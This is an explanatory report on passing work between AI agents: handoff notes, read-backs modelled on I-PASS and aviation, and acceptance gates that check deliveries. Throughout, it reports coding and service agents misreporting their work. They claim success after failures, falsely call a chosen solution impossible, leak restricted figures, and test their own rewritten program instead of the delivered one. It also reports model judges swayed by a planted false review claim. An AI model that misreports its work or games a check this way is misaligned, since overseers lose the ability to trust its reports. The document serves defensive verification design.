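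Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined a coding agent that had chosen a solution but not yet built it when the system shortened its context. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its earlier solution was impossible. They reran the session 35 times with each of three ways of shortening the context. Their method keeps every user message and all the agent's visible prose word for word, reduces each tool call to a short signature, and tells the agent what kinds of material were removed. The agent kept to its plan about twice as often with this method as with a model-written summary. A rival method with its own search tool did no better than the summary, so a search tool alone is not enough.

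This is only one session, and the researchers were testing their own software. Still, it supports copying the user's requests exactly and listing what the note omits and where to find it, both of which take little effort.

### What a successor gains from a note

The worlds isolate one kind of knowledge, while a real takeover involves many. In their experiment with interrupted software repairs, KC and Budathoki compared three additions to the files: the full record, a free-form summary and a structured note. The table shows the median number of tokens the successor read over the whole takeover and the share of tasks solved.

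| What the successor received | Tokens, Qwen | Solved, Qwen | Tokens, Devstral | Solved, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 1.63 million | 46.4% | 3.94 million | 34.3% |
| Full record | 0.81 million | 52.5% | 1.66 million | 49.2% |
| Free summary | 0.60 million | 51.4% | 2.30 million | 43.6% |
| Structured note | 0.66 million | 50.8% | 2.30 million | 44.8% |

Even the full record, which made the first message very long, at least halved the total because the successor needed fewer steps. The full record gave the lowest total for Devstral, and the free summary gave the lowest for Qwen. These totals don't include writing the notes.

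The gains in tasks solved from both kinds of note were statistically significant with Devstral but not with Qwen or a third model, Gemma. In 61 of the 181 takeovers, the predecessor had already solved the task, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. A note saves work but doesn't make up for weak programming ability. On the 110 tasks that still needed finishing, successors with files alone solved 13.6 to 23.6 percent, depending on the model, and the best form of context raised this to between 23.6 and 28.2 percent.

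In the structured notes, ordinary code filled in whatever it could read from the logs, such as the changed files, the last test command and its result. A model wrote the rest: its understanding of the problem, the work done, the remaining doubts, what might need undoing and the recommended next step. This division is sensible because a model might misreport which test failed, while code copies it from the logs. These notes also help an agent resume after a failure.

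### Why fixed fields help in some studies and not in others

The studies seem to disagree about whether a note should have fixed fields. One result in the table comes from *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used the small model Qwen3-8B to pass a user's requirements from an orchestrator to other agents.

| What the note had to carry | Measure | Free text | Fixed fields |
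|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules from 29-word transcripts, GPT-5-mini | Rule survival | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Usage rules from 493 recorded runs | Rule survival | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Hidden rules of a world, gpt-6.1-sol | Marks out of 5 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| State of a software repair, Qwen | Tasks solved | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| A user's requirements, Qwen3-8B | Decisions that broke one | 62.5% | 56.2% |

A field reminds the writer to include something, which helps if the writer has the information and would otherwise drop it, as in the recorded runs. This explains most of the conflict. For the very short transcripts, GPT-5-mini's free summaries were about three times as long as the source, so the model had no need to drop anything. In the worlds, the writer had not yet worked out the rules, and an empty heading could not supply them.

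Extra length can't explain the whole gain from typed fields. On the recorded runs, notes with typed fields were 30 percent longer than the source, while free summaries were 45 percent shorter. But a simple template that separated facts from background kept rules even better, at 0.79, and was 36 percent shorter than the source.

The choice of fields also matters. KC and Budathoki describe one repair in which only the structured note led to a solution, because it recorded the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its partial fix. In another, the structured note left the test status unclear and the successor failed, while successors with the full record or the free summary succeeded. A structured note also needs room for free text, to hold information its designer did not foresee.

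A field has no effect unless the receiver or a program acts on it. Chen and colleagues had the orchestrator write each requirement as an exact quotation with a condition that code could test. When nobody tampered with the requirements, the share of decisions that broke one fell to 14.6 percent, mostly because the system refused to act in 35.4 percent of runs. Correct decisions rose only from 43.8 percent with unchecked fields to 47.9 percent. The researchers also studied deliberate tampering, which calls for other defences.

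### Choosing what to send

| Form | Cost | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | About 87,000 characters in the first message of a software takeover | Nothing, but the receiver may overlook a rule in it |
| Free summary | About 10,000 characters, including the task itself | Restrictions, doubts and approvals still needed |
| Structured note | About the same | Anything without a field |
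| Note written from the full record | A short note, plus storage and a rereading for every handoff | Details that the writer still considers unimportant |

The full record is a good choice when it is short and the receiver is allowed to see all of it, but the receiver may still violate the limits it contains. When Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the whole transcript, including every limit, GPT-5-mini still disclosed the sensitive fact in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 11. A full record can also contain confidential material that the receiver doesn't need.

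For most other handoffs, the evidence favours a note written partly by a program and partly by a model. The program copies the restrictions and the user's own requests word for word, so that no model can soften them. The model writes the rest from the full record, and the note gives the record's location. No experiment has tested this exact combination, but some evidence supports copying rules separately. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Chen et al., 2026) found that side constraints disappear in summaries and that giving them a separate channel restores them.

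### A bad note and a good one

Suppose A has done its work correctly, with every amount in euros and West's restriction attached. The orchestrator now writes a note for C:

> Last quarter's sales were 4.2 million euros in North, 3.1 million in South and 1.9 million in West, 9.2 million in all. West is still unaudited, so please use discretion. B's forecast is attached. The investor report is due at noon.

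Every fact in this note is correct, and it mentions the problem with West. But it turns the ban on publication into a request for discretion, the wording that failed in up to 73 percent of Wang and colleagues' tests. C doesn't learn who could clear the figure or what to do in the meantime, and the deadline gives C a reason to go ahead. C will probably print 1.9 million, perhaps with a footnote that it is unaudited.

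A better note uses the four fields of a blocker:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft the quarterly report for investors |
| Figures for publication | North 4,200,000 euros and South 3,100,000 euros, already converted |
| Stop status | Do not publish West's sales or anything from which a reader could work them out, including the company total and the forecast |
| Ledger's own words | "Unaudited; not for publication before finance signs off" |
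| Prerequisite | Finance's written approval of the West figure |
| Authority | The finance director |
| Fallback | Write the other parts, mark the gaps "awaiting approval" and return the report as a draft |
| Not yet known | When finance will decide |
| Left out of this note | West's figure, the company total and B's forecast, which the orchestrator holds |
| Sources | The version and row of the North and South ledgers for each figure |

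The most effective change is to withhold West's figure from C. In Wang and colleagues' tests, notes that included the limit but left out the sensitive fact led to no disclosures. C still needs the stop status, because it might find the figure in a shared folder or try to estimate it. The orchestrator's program can copy the ledger's words directly from A's delivery. Because the date is unknown, the orchestrator should ask finance now instead of at noon.

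The note depends on how well A searched for restrictions, and C has to recognise the cases that the stop status covers. If C found the company's growth rate in a shared file and printed it, a reader with the previous quarter's report could calculate the new total and subtract the figures for North and South.

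## Confirming that the receiver has understood

Even a complete handoff note doesn't show the sender how the receiver has read it. C might take the ban on West's sales to cover the table of regions but not the chart below it, and the orchestrator would find out only when the draft came back. In a read-back, the receiver restates the brief so that the sender can correct errors before work starts. Doctors, laboratories and pilots already do this, and researchers have measured some of the results.

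### Why the last word belongs to the receiver

Many hospitals structure their handoffs with I-PASS, which the physician Amy Starmer and her team developed for doctors changing shifts. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) explains its five parts. The last column of the table adds each part's counterpart in the handoff to C.

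| Part | Speaker | Content | Counterpart for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | Sender | Whether the patient is stable, needs watching or is unstable | The warning that West's figure is restricted |
| **P**atient summary | Sender | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the plan | The task and the figures |
| **A**ction list | Sender | What the next doctor must do | Draft the report and mark the gaps |
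| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | Sender | What might go wrong, and what to do then | Return a draft if finance has not approved the figure |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | Receiver | A summary of the essentials, for the sender to correct | C's read-back |

The receiver does the last part of the handoff because senders are poor judges of what got across. *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) is based on interviews with interns, or first-year doctors, in paediatrics at the University of Chicago. Outgoing interns predicted what their replacements would list as the most important information about each patient, and the replacements were then asked for their own lists. Although the interns rated their handoffs highly, the most important item failed to get across 60 percent of the time across 72 patients, and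 the interns disagreed about the reasons behind 60 percent of the items.

These interns worked in good conditions, talking in a dedicated room with more experienced physicians supervising, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010). Boaz Keysar, a psychologist who worked on the study, says in the article, "It's very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood." The 60 percent figure probably overstates how much information was lost, because a replacement could have heard an item without considering it important. But misjudging an item's importance can do as much damage as missing it, as when an agent treats a ban as a passing remark.

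The interns conveyed instructions better than background, getting across 65 percent of to-do items and 69 percent of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38 percent of other knowledge about the patient. Wang and colleagues found the opposite weakness in language models' short notes, which kept nearly all the facts but lost many of the rules. The comparison is loose because one study measured what listeners considered important and the other measured what written summaries contained. Still, it suggests that a read-back between agents should give a lot of space to constraints.

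A receiver can ask about a gap it has noticed, but it also needs to read the information back, which can reveal a mistake it hasn't noticed. Huber and colleagues simulated a Friday-evening handoff in which 30 physicians in Geneva each took over four patients. All 30 asked questions, but only one summarised the information back, and only for one patient.

### Better handoffs and fewer errors

The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from a study of 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, recorded errors on a children's ward at each hospital for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and recorded errors for another six, at the same time of year as the first period.

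| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that an error caused | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, as one would expect if the programme prevented errors and the wards had not simply received healthier patients.

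The before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, because no group of hospitals went without the programme over the same period. The nurses who collected the data also knew which period they were in, although the physicians who classified each incident did not.

Besides I-PASS itself, the programme included a two-hour workshop, an hour of simulation, a computer course, training for senior staff, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much the read-back contributed. Read-backs became more common at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, about half of the total, hardly changed. That is a little discouraging for read-backs in particular, because they should protect exact details such as doses.

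*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handoffs at two trauma centres. Eight of nine elements of a good handoff became more common and remained so 18 months later. But among 1,984 patients, the rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not change significantly.

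With so few patients, the researchers could have missed a real benefit, and readmissions have many causes besides handoffs. They also checked only whether a document contained each of the nine elements, not whether the content was accurate, and the receiver's summary was not one of the nine. The result is therefore mainly a reason for caution about relying on better forms. An orchestrator that checks only whether every field of a note is filled in could likewise get more complete notes without better outcomes.

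If handoffs lose vital information, patients whose care is handed off should do worse. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled studies of operations during which one anaesthetist replaced another. They report a 44 percent higher risk of death or serious complications with a handoff. But six of the eight studies behind that figure have ratios between 0.89 and 1.12 in the review's own table, so a pooled ratio of 1.44 looks too high. Thirteen of the review's 14 studies also used past hospital records, in which difficult operations may have involved both more handoffs and more complications.

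The fourteenth study, the HandiCAP trial of 2022, randomly assigned 1,772 patients to have a handoff or not. The odds of death, readmission or serious complications were slightly lower with a handoff (odds ratio 0.89, 95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10). So a handoff need not do noticeable harm. One possible reason is that the incoming anaesthetist can look at the patient, the monitors and the chart. An agent that can open the original ledgers has a similar advantage, but C has to rely on what it receives.

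### What read-backs catch and what they miss

More direct evidence comes from laboratories that telephone urgent test results to hospital staff. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004), Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues had the person who took the call repeat the message. In 822 calls, this revealed and corrected 29 errors, or 3.5 percent. Repeating the message took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error found. The researchers did not measure how many of the errors would have harmed a patient.

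In aviation, the pilot repeats the controller's instruction, which is called read-back, and the controller must listen for mistakes, which is called hear-back. Kim Cardosi's studies of control towers, from 1993 and 1996, found mistakes in at most 1 percent of read-backs, but 40 percent of those mistakes went uncorrected. The sender can therefore miss an error even when the receiver's reply reveals it. Studies from the 1990s, reviewed by Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), also found more read-back errors as controllers' messages became more complex.

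A correct read-back can also confirm a wrong instruction. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) summarises an earlier study of cases in which controllers lost contact with an aircraft. Controllers had failed to issue a new radio frequency in 22 percent of the cases and had given the wrong one in 14 percent. Pilots' mistakes accounted for 13 percent. If a pilot accurately repeats a wrong frequency, the read-back matches what the controller said, so the controller can catch the error only by comparing the read-back with the correct frequency.

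*Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (2025) describes a trauma patient with O-negative blood who received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken order. Repeating such an order word for word does not supply the missing information.

People also stop doing read-backs. At a children's hospital in West Virginia, receivers summarised 97 percent of handoffs soon after staff adopted I-PASS. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) found that 18 months later the share had fallen to 25 percent, even with new software that laid out every patient's details in I-PASS order. An hour's retraining raised it only to 37 percent. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff in a pilot project at a large city hospital used a written I-PASS tool 45 percent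 of the time and abandoned it when the project ended.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full read-backs by pilots, who have to repeat instructions, rose from 60 percent in 1996 to more than 82 percent in 2004. An orchestrator can go further by refusing to release a task until it has a read-back. This ensures that a read-back exists, but not that it is correct. In *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) recorded a rise in receivers' summaries from 67 to 96 percent after training at a hospital in Sudan, but the study did not assess whether the summaries were correct.

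### A procedure for agents

These results suggest the following procedure for a handoff between agents:

1. The orchestrator sends the brief. Its program lets the receiver open the inputs but holds back any tool that can change files or send messages.
2. The receiver restates the goal, the constraints and the done-condition, which is what must be true for the work to count as finished. It also lists anything that is missing or contradictory.
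3. Ordinary code compares the exact items, such as file paths, dates, units and limits. The sender compares the rest.
4. The receiver starts, asks or refuses, and the program records which.

The read-back should be checked against the contract instead of the brief, just as a controller should check a read-back against the right frequency. In the *AppSci-Bench* case, a read-back could have matched the brief perfectly, and only a comparison with the orchestrator's own instructions would have shown that the field name was missing.

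The receiver's response depends on what it finds:

| What the receiver finds | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the brief, and inputs that meet the precondition | Start | A has three readable ledgers and clear dates |
| A gap that it can fill from a source it may open | Look it up and include the answer in the read-back | A finds North's unit in the ledger heading |
| Two readings that would lead to different results | Ask, and describe both | B asks whether 4,200 means euros or thousands of euros |
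| Instructions that contradict each other | Ask which one has priority | C must print the company's total but must not reveal West's share |
| A task that it may not do, or a precondition that the sender cannot meet | Refuse, and give the reason | The orchestrator asks C to publish West's figure without finance's approval |

Refusing at this stage wastes little work, and the orchestrator still has time to change the plan. The A2A protocol already has task states for both refusing and asking for more input.

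Questions need limits too, or two agents can keep asking each other for clarification, as in the case Ye and Tan describe. A simple rule is to let the receiver send all its questions in one message, then pass anything unresolved to a person. The receiver should also ask only when the answer would change its work. A general instruction to ask or refuse when in doubt could make agents too cautious, as the list of rules in the prompt did in Xiao and colleagues' test.

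The procedure can't rely on the receiver to notice every problem unprompted, because an agent may guess instead of asking, as the subagent in the *AppSci-Bench* case did. Asking about a specific risk seems to help. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, receivers of mostly damaged notes recognised the blocker far more often when their instructions told them to check for authorisation. A read-back form should therefore have a field for each known risk, such as the unit, the approval needed and the person who can give it. Each field should allow the answer "not stated", so the receiver doesn't have to invent one.

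A plan can be part of the read-back, because it shows what the receiver intends to do. But in He and colleagues' tests of Soteria, checking plans in advance prevented few violations unless a monitor also enforced the rules during the work. An agent can state an acceptable plan and then not follow it, so a read-back can't replace limits on what the agent can do.

### Two read-backs from agent B

In the original quarterly report, B received three sales figures without units. Here are two read-backs that B could have sent before starting its forecast:

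| Item | Read-back that hides the error | Read-back that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Forecast next quarter's sales | Forecast next quarter's sales in euros |
| Starting figures | 4,200, 3,100,000 and 1,900,000 | North 4,200 euros, South 3,100,000 euros and West 1,900,000 euros |
| Unit | No entry | Not stated in the brief; euros assumed |
| Total | No entry | 5,004,200 euros |
| Largest region | No entry | South; North has less than 0.1 percent of sales |
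| Done-condition | A range, with the growth assumption stated | A range in euros, with the growth assumption stated |

The first read-back repeats the brief accurately and completely, including the numbers, so the orchestrator might reasonably approve it despite B's mistake. In the second, B makes the same mistake but states what follows from it, so code can compare the total with finance's 9.2 million euros and stop the handoff. Even without finance's figure, someone who knows the company would see that its largest region has almost disappeared.

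The difference can be stated exactly. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be two ways to read a brief, and let $a(q, r)$ be the correct answer to question $q$ under reading $r$. An answer can show which reading the receiver has adopted only if

$$a(q, r_1) \neq a(q, r_2)$$

A question can confirm understanding only if a misreading would change the answer. For example, the receiver might not know whether North's sales are in euros or in thousands of euros. Asking "What share of sales does North have?" would expose a misreading, because the answer is less than 0.1 percent under one reading and about 46 percent under the other. Asking "Which three figures will you use?" would not, because the answer is the same under both. Good questions therefore ask for a consequence of the brief, such as a total, a sample result or a decision in a test case.

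The same approach works for constraints. C could repeat "do not publish West's sales or anything from which a reader could work them out" without applying the ban to the company's total. The orchestrator can ask whether C may print the total beside the figures for North and South, and what C will return if finance hasn't replied by noon. The correct answers are "no" and "a draft with the gaps marked".

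### Where agents differ from doctors and pilots

The laboratory's 3.5 percent is a poor guide to how many errors agents would catch, because a telephone call can garble a number, while a text message normally arrives as written. Lennertz and colleagues say that written messages to pilots are immune to read-back and hear-back errors, though a controller can still send the wrong instruction and a pilot can misread the right one. Between agents, the errors left for a read-back to catch are mostly omissions and misinterpretations. Exact repetition is weak evidence against both, because a language model can copy a sentence from its context window without applying it to the task.

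Agents also depend less on a summary than doctors, who can't hand over their memory of a whole shift. An orchestrator can pass on the whole record if it is short enough and the receiver is allowed to see it. The receiver may still overlook a rule in the record, as GPT-5-mini often did with the complete transcript in Wang and colleagues' tests, so a question about the rule would be useful even when no information is missing.

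Quizzing an agent is easier than quizzing a doctor at the end of a night shift, so an orchestrator can send the same brief to several copies of the receiver and compare their answers. If some copies of B take North's sales to be 4,200 euros and others 4.2 million, the brief is ambiguous. Agreement is less informative, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The agent that does the work should still send its own read-back, because a model can respond differently from one run to the next.

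Time pressure also matters less, though a read-back still adds a message in each direction. Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*, found that staff in an emergency department wanted the receiver to wait until the end and then summarise each patient in a sentence or two. Agents could borrow this arrangement for a different reason. If A, B and C all send read-backs before any of them starts, the orchestrator can compare them. A would promise figures "as they appear in the ledger" and B would expect figures in euros, so the orchestrator could see the mismatch before A opened a ledger.

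A mistaken belief that both agents share is harder to catch. Suppose the orchestrator also believes that all three ledgers are in euros. It asks B for North's sales in euros, B answers 4,200, and the orchestrator approves the answer. More questions from the orchestrator won't help unless one leads to an answer that it recognises as impossible. B's answer needs to be checked against a source that neither agent wrote, such as finance's total or the heading of North's ledger.

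## Checking the delivery before the next agent starts

A read-back can show that B understood the brief, but not that B did the work. When the delivery comes back, the orchestrator must decide whether the next agent may build on it. It does this at an acceptance gate, where it holds the delivery until a check has passed. A gate can fail by letting through a delivery that breaks the contract (a false pass) or by stopping one that meets it (a false alarm).

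### Why the report is not evidence

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and compared their claims with the record of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37.24 percent), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims.

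To find out what goes wrong, the researchers separately classified 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin passed a test with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent assured the user that it would start. It hung |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent cut a code checker's output down to the number of files checked, then reported "All clean" |
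| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it from the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health result came from the previous version |

In one case of overstated success, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting approval to join the main program. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request took its code from the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded to the main copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried a different branch name, again in the wrong copy, before it found the mistake. The merge had succeeded, but the tests didn't check where the agent uploaded the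 code. A program could have caught the error by comparing the agent's new version with the one the pull request pointed to.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a detector that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into separate claims and checks each against the agent's log for the four kinds of error. The baseline used the same model and log but was prompted only to say whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06 percent, compared with 80.42 percent for the baseline. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so it penalises both misses and false alarms. FaithDetector found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 percent for the baseline.

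FaithDetector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and the same researchers designed the detector and labelled the claims. It also reads only the log, so it can't determine where an upload went if nothing in the log shows it.

False reports are common outside programming too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of simulated customer service. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of the failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, it did so in 3 percent. Telecom is only one area and may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the outcome.

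### Letting the state of the service decide

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, take the decision about completion away from the agent. They call their method an execution-grounded completion contract, and tested it on a storage service whose sites belong to different operators, so that a change at one site takes time to reach the others. It works as follows:

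1. Before the agent receives the task, an operator fills in a template with a predicate, a condition on the state of the service that code can evaluate as true or false. For copying a file, the predicate is that the file at the target site has the expected size. The operator also fixes the start time, the deadline, the responsible party and the recovery policy.
2. A separate program, the verifier, reads the state every three seconds until the deadline. It runs outside the agent's session, has read-only access and gives no weight to the agent's report.
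3. The verdict is Fulfilled if a reading satisfied the predicate in time, Violated if readable evidence did not establish it in time, and NotDetermined if the verifier could not read enough to decide.
4. The gate releases the agent's completion report only after a Fulfilled verdict.
5. After a violation, the recovery depends on the cause. If the agent never made a valid request for the right target, the system calls it again with the correct target. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the system waits and looks again. If both went wrong, it does both. If the cause is unclear, it escalates and checks once more.

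Let $P$ be the predicate, $t_i$ the time of a reading, $s_i$ the state at that time and $d$ the deadline. Then

$$\text{Fulfilled} \iff \exists\, i:\; t_i \le d \;\wedge\; P(s_i)$$

A failed reading never counts as success. A file that arrives after the deadline does not change a Violated verdict. The record then contains a missed deadline followed by a verified recovery, which matters if a later agent relied on the original time.

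The researchers ran seven models eight times each on two tasks with a 30-second deadline: copying a file to a named site and deleting a file from every site. They repeated the copying task with a 35-second transfer delay, so that no copy could arrive in time even though every call succeeded and the service appeared healthy. They used these runs, which had no gate, to compare five ways to decide whether a task was complete.

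| What decides | Copying: false passes, of 23 failures | Copying: false alarms, of 33 successes | Delayed copying: false passes, of 56 failures | Deletion: false passes, of 16 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Successful calls and a healthy service | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A model judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
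| Readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the researchers used that policy as the standard for the other four. The model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looks safe only if its false alarms are ignored. It accepted nothing on the deletion task, where it rejected or failed to decide on even the 40 successful deletions. A single reading of the state was almost perfect for copying but let through more than half of the failed deletions.

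The agent had read the state at least once before 20 of the 21 false reports on copying. In six of these cases, it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. In five, it took acceptance of the transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and in four it mistook the size of the whole folder for the size of the file. In the other five, the file arrived, but too late. The contract must therefore name the right thing to check as well as tell the agent to check its work.

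Giving the agent the contract helps. In a separate comparison, agents that saw the target, the predicate and the deadline failed in 8 of 56 runs, compared with 23 of 56 for agents that did not. But the agents that saw the contract still reported six of their eight failures as complete.

With the gate on, all 56 ordinary copying runs ended in a verified copy, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. Of the 56 delayed runs, 53 recovered after missing the deadline and three were explicitly marked unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109 accepted copies, which puts the true rate of such contradictions below about 3.4 percent. All 50 deletion runs also succeeded.

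Matching the recovery to the cause was worthwhile. Always waiting would have completed at most 40 of the 56 ordinary runs, because waiting can't supply a request the agent never made. Identifying the cause was harder than checking the outcome. In 18 of 55 delayed runs, the agent made no valid request, so there was no evidence of the slow transfer. When the researchers judged 39 other violations themselves, their diagnosis matched the program's on 28. A wrong diagnosis can waste an attempt, but it can't cause a false pass, because the verifier tests the predicate again.

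These results cover one service, two task types, contracts filled in from templates, and agents that made mistakes but did not try to cheat. The predicate for copying checks only a file's size, so a corrupted file of the right size would pass. Most handoffs also involve some work for which nobody can write a predicate, so an orchestrator needs other ways to check that part.

### The order of the checks

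| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Form: code compares the delivery with the schema | Missing fields, text in place of a number | Wrong values in the right form |
| Completeness: code compares the items with the contract's list | A skipped ledger, a claim without the required evidence | Requirements that nobody listed |
| Reconciliation: code compares values with their sources | Copying errors, wrong units, figures from an old version | Errors in the source, facts the agent left out |
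| Execution or state: code runs the product or inspects what changed | Work that fails, never happened or went to the wrong place | Conditions that the test did not cover |
| Model judge: a model answers what code cannot test | Problems of meaning, such as a note that restricts a figure | Errors that sound convincing; it also raises false alarms |
| Person | Questions of preference and authority, unclear evidence | Faults that reviewers overlook |

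The order matters because the later checks rely on the earlier ones. A program can't add amounts that arrive as text, and judging whether a forecast is persuasive is pointless if it starts from the wrong sales figures. The early checks also tend to use few resources.

A completeness check should ask for evidence on each item instead of accepting a general claim that everything is finished. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) gave a model six duties for taking on a new supplier and left out the evidence for one of them. A setup that relied on the model's own claims closed the task in all three runs, even though the model had first reviewed its plan. A program that compared each receipt with a definition of "done" kept the unproved item open in all three. Salas wrote the case and planted the gap, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it would matter.

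A completeness rule can also require the wrong things. Salas tried another such rule on 30 sets of documents prepared separately from the rule. It blocked all 23 sets that reviewers considered incomplete, but it also blocked all seven that they considered complete. An orchestrator's developers should test such a rule on deliveries known to be good before they let it stop work.

Reconciliation has to establish that the evidence exists and belongs to the right object and version. The agent that reported a healthy deployment had a genuine health result, but it was for the older program. For a sales figure, the check should open the exact row and ledger version that A cited. It won't find anything A left out, because it rereads only the rows A cited.

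An execution test has to resemble the way the next agent will use the product. The plugin in Yang and colleagues' table started in 19 milliseconds with the stand-in but hung in the real program. A more accurate report would have mentioned both the successful test and the part still untested, and the gate could then have run that part. For tasks that change data, a simple state check can be useful. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses a rule that compares only whether the task called for a change with whether a change took place. The rule doesn't check whether the agent changed the right thing, but it requires just one fact about the task in advance.

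### How reliable are model judges?

Im tested that rule against model judges on 120 customer-service conversations that two people had labelled. In 11 of them, the agent had changed data when it should not have, for example by cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. In 55, the agent had done everything right. Each judge read the full transcript, with or without the company's policy.

| Judge | Forbidden changes accepted, of 11 | Correct conversations rejected, of 55 |
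|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule in code | 0 | 2 |

The rule's perfect score on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because the rule is built to detect unexpected changes. It missed 25 conversations in which a change was due but the agent got the content or timing wrong. The judges' results are more worrying, because a stronger model with more information became stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. Consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is reliable either. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 percent of 2,160 conversations but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on 56.2 percent.

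Newer judges have the same difficulty with code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers, which included four Claude models and Kimi K3, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The strict ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Yet GPT-6 Astra also runs FaithDetector, which raised few false alarms. FaithDetector had to decide only whether the log supported one claim, while the reviewers had to decide whether a whole program was right. That much narrower question may explain the difference, but the two tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

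Advani also found that AI judges gave agents more credit for confident closing messages, whatever the outcome. The study tested how well five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could judge whether an agent had really finished its task. Even with the full task specification, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the agent's closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

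Judges can still be misled when they have tools to inspect the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let four judges query databases, open files and run code, then added one false sentence saying an expert had already reviewed the work. With that sentence present, a judge reversed up to 40 percent of the verdicts it had previously got right. In one run, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still rejected the delivery. When the two Claude judges made such reversals, they usually reached the right conclusion first and then deferred to the supposed expert.

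With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a line warning the judge not to rely on earlier reviews cut these reversals from 18 to 5 percent, but it also cut the cases in which the sentence corrected a mistaken verdict from 30 to 12 percent. Brown and colleagues did not test an agent's report on its own work, but such a report also gives the judge a conclusion. So it makes sense to let the judge assess the product without the report, then check the report's claims separately.

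A judge that can run code may still not test the delivery. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and had permission to run them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and then ran only that version. The orchestrator should run the delivered program itself and give the judge the result.

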